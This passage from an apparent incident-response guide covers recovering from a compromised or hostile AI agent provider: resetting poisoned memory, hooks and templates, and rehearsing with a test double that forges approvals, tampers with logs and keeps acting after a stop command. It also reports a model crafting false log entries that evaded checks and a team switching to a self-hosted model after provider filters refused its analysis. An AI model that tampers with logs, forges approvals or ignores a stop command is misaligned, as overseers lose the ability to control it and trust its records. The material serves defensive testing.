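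A self-hosted model can also help investigate an intrusion, as Hugging Face found in July 2026. To reconstruct what happened, its responders wanted AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions. They first tried leading commercial models through the providers' interfaces. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The responders then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines. By Hugging Face's account, the analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and neither the attackers' data nor the stolen credentials in it left the company's systems.

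Hugging Face advises others to choose and test such a model before an incident. This is even more important for a firm investigating its own provider. If the firm sent its logs to that provider's model, the intruder would learn what the firm had found and could write the analysis it got back. A responder can't always tell which provider to avoid, as Hugging Face did not know at the time that the attacking agents were OpenAI's.

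### Why a new model is not enough

Before reconnecting any agent, the firm has to reset any stored state from the old agent that can carry a hidden instruction. Matsuoka lists the kinds of state and how to reset each. The last column applies the list to the invented firm.

| Where an instruction can survive | How to reset it | In the invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights and adaptations | Replace with a known good version | A different model, or an older copy with a verified digest |
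| Files that accompany the model, such as chat templates | Reinstall | The template that turns an invoice into a prompt |
| Memory, document indexes, summaries and past experience | Rebuild from records of known origin | A note that a supplier "has changed banks" |
| Start-up instructions and identity files | Restore from a signed copy the agent can't edit | The agent's standing instructions |
| Skills, plugins and automatic hooks | Remove, rebuild the machine, replace every credential within reach | An add-on that reads PDF files |
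| Current e-mails, documents and web pages | Clear from the agent's context and quarantine | The invoice that triggered the attack |
| Permissions and the systems they reach | Revoke, reissue and check the target systems | The supplier list and the payment limits |

In May 2026, according to Matsuoka, malware known as Mini Shai-Hulud spread through about 323 software packages and added a hook to a coding agent's settings file. The hook ran whenever a session began, stole credentials again and looked for other projects to infect. Switching to a new model or clearing the conversation would not have removed it.

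Restoring a backup, the usual answer, may not remove the instruction, because the firm may not know when the compromise began and the backup may already contain it. The agent may also have had access to the backups. Matsuoka recommends rebuilding memory from records whose origin the firm can trace, instead of restoring the whole database. Matsuoka also recommends keeping at least one backup offline or under separate administration. For the invented firm, most of the agent's useful memory is facts about suppliers, which staff can recreate from contracts and purchase orders.

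Staff should quarantine the old state before they delete it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends recording where each item came from and what the agent derived from it, because deleting a poisoned note also removes the evidence of what it affected. Its list of things to trace includes cached plans, shared files and outputs that have already left the system. If a false bank account reached the supplier list, staff have to correct the list and check every payment made to that account.

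Buyers can't assume that an agent product supports any of this. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) reviewed 63 public descriptions of agents and found recovery or rollback clearly described in two and partly described in 38. The products may have features that these descriptions omit, but a buyer would have to ask.

After the rebuild, the firm should restore the agent's authority in stages. Matsuoka would first replace the credentials, check the rules on the gate and run harmless test cases before gradually restoring network and messaging access. The firm might let the new agent propose payments for a week while staff make them by hand, and then allow it to pay small invoices.

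### Rehearsing with a hostile test double

The firm can test all of this without a real attack by replacing the provider with a test double, a program that imitates the provider's interface but does what the testers choose. The harness connects to the test double, and the executor connects to a test account at the bank. Everything else should be the firm's real system, including its administrators, sign-in service and alerts.

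| What the test double does | Pass criterion | Sign of a hidden dependency |
|---|---|---|
| Proposes forbidden payments: an unlisted supplier, $5,001 without approval, an invoice already paid, a total above $50,000 in a day | The bank receives no instruction, and the gate's log shows each proposal and the reason for refusal | The gate contacts the provider before it decides |
| Forges approvals: a message in the provider's format, an old approval, a real approval with a new amount, a new key in the director's name | The executor refuses every one | The executor accepts an identity that the provider's sign-in service has vouched for |
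| Alters its logs: removes, edits or reorders records, cuts off the end, rebuilds the whole chain | The comparison finds every change, and staff can reconstruct the day without the provider's log | The firm's "independent" log turns out to be an import of the provider's |
| Confirms the stop command, then continues: sends more proposals, runs a job it scheduled earlier, uses a stored mailbox token | No payment leaves after the executor stops, the mail server refuses the token, and staff list unresolved payments as unresolved | Staff can't stop the executor without logging in through the provider |
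| Stops responding | Staff begin manual payments within the planned time | Alerts fail, or the emergency instructions are in a document on the provider's platform |

The list of log changes is based on tests in *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026). The testers should make the same changes to a copy of the firm's log, including a complete rebuild, which only the outside time-stamps can reveal.

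Matsuoka separates four outcomes of such a test: the agent recognises the attack, the agent refuses it, an outside control blocks the action, or the system recovers without loss. Only the last two count here, because the test double replaces the model. He also recommends giving the attackers full knowledge of the defences. To test their log comparison this way, Dai and colleagues gave a model the rules and asked it to add false entries that would pass. All 65 attempts with newly written text failed, but all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence succeeded, a gap that a fixed list of attacks might never have revealed. A one-line repair stopped all 50 attempts in the next round but caused false alarms on 2 of 21 clean records in one format.

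The testers should also time how long staff take to notice the first false proposal, to stop the executor, and to have every credential revoked. They should then block the real provider's addresses for a working day and see what else breaks. This may reveal dependencies that nobody listed, such as a spreadsheet add-in that staff use to check invoices.

### How much a clean result proves

If the testers run 300 independent attacks and none succeeds, the firm can use the formula for clean replays to say with 95% confidence that the breach rate is below about 1%, but only for the kinds of attack it sampled. If the 300 attacks are split evenly among four kinds, the bound for any one kind is 1 − 0.05^(1/75), or about 3.9%. If one of the 300 succeeds, the overall bound rises to about 1.6%. The firm then has to repair the fault and start counting again, because the earlier trials tested a different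 system.

At a breach rate just under 1%, an attacker who can try 300 times has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The payment caps and a quick cut-off therefore remain necessary even after a rehearsal with no breaches.

The trials also have to be independent. A gate with fixed rules makes the same decision on identical requests, so sending one forged approval 300 times amounts to a single trial. The testers should vary the amounts, suppliers, timing and order of requests, and choose the cases at random. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports that a keyed hash chain exposed all 500 attempted alterations. But those attempts were 100 repetitions of each of five methods, on logs of ten entries, by an attacker without the key. The result confirms that the five checks work, but it is weaker evidence than 500 independent trials would provide.

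People are harder to test in large numbers. If staff handle ten surprise drills correctly, the upper bound on their failure rate is still about 26%. More drills would help, but each one takes time, and staff who expect a drill may behave differently. It is probably more useful to watch a few drills closely and fix whatever confused people.

Each of these published tests covers one part of the rehearsal. Khan tested stop controls, Zhu and Wang tested late actions, and Dai and colleagues tested false records. None of them tested a complete working installation and its staff against a hostile provider, so their results can't replace the firm's own rehearsal.

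The rehearsal should also use everyday settings. Matsuoka cites a study of AgentWorm, an attack that spreads from agent to agent. In tests, a sandbox completely stopped the full chain of infection, but none of the 82 public configurations the researchers examined for the same kind of agent had the sandbox switched on.
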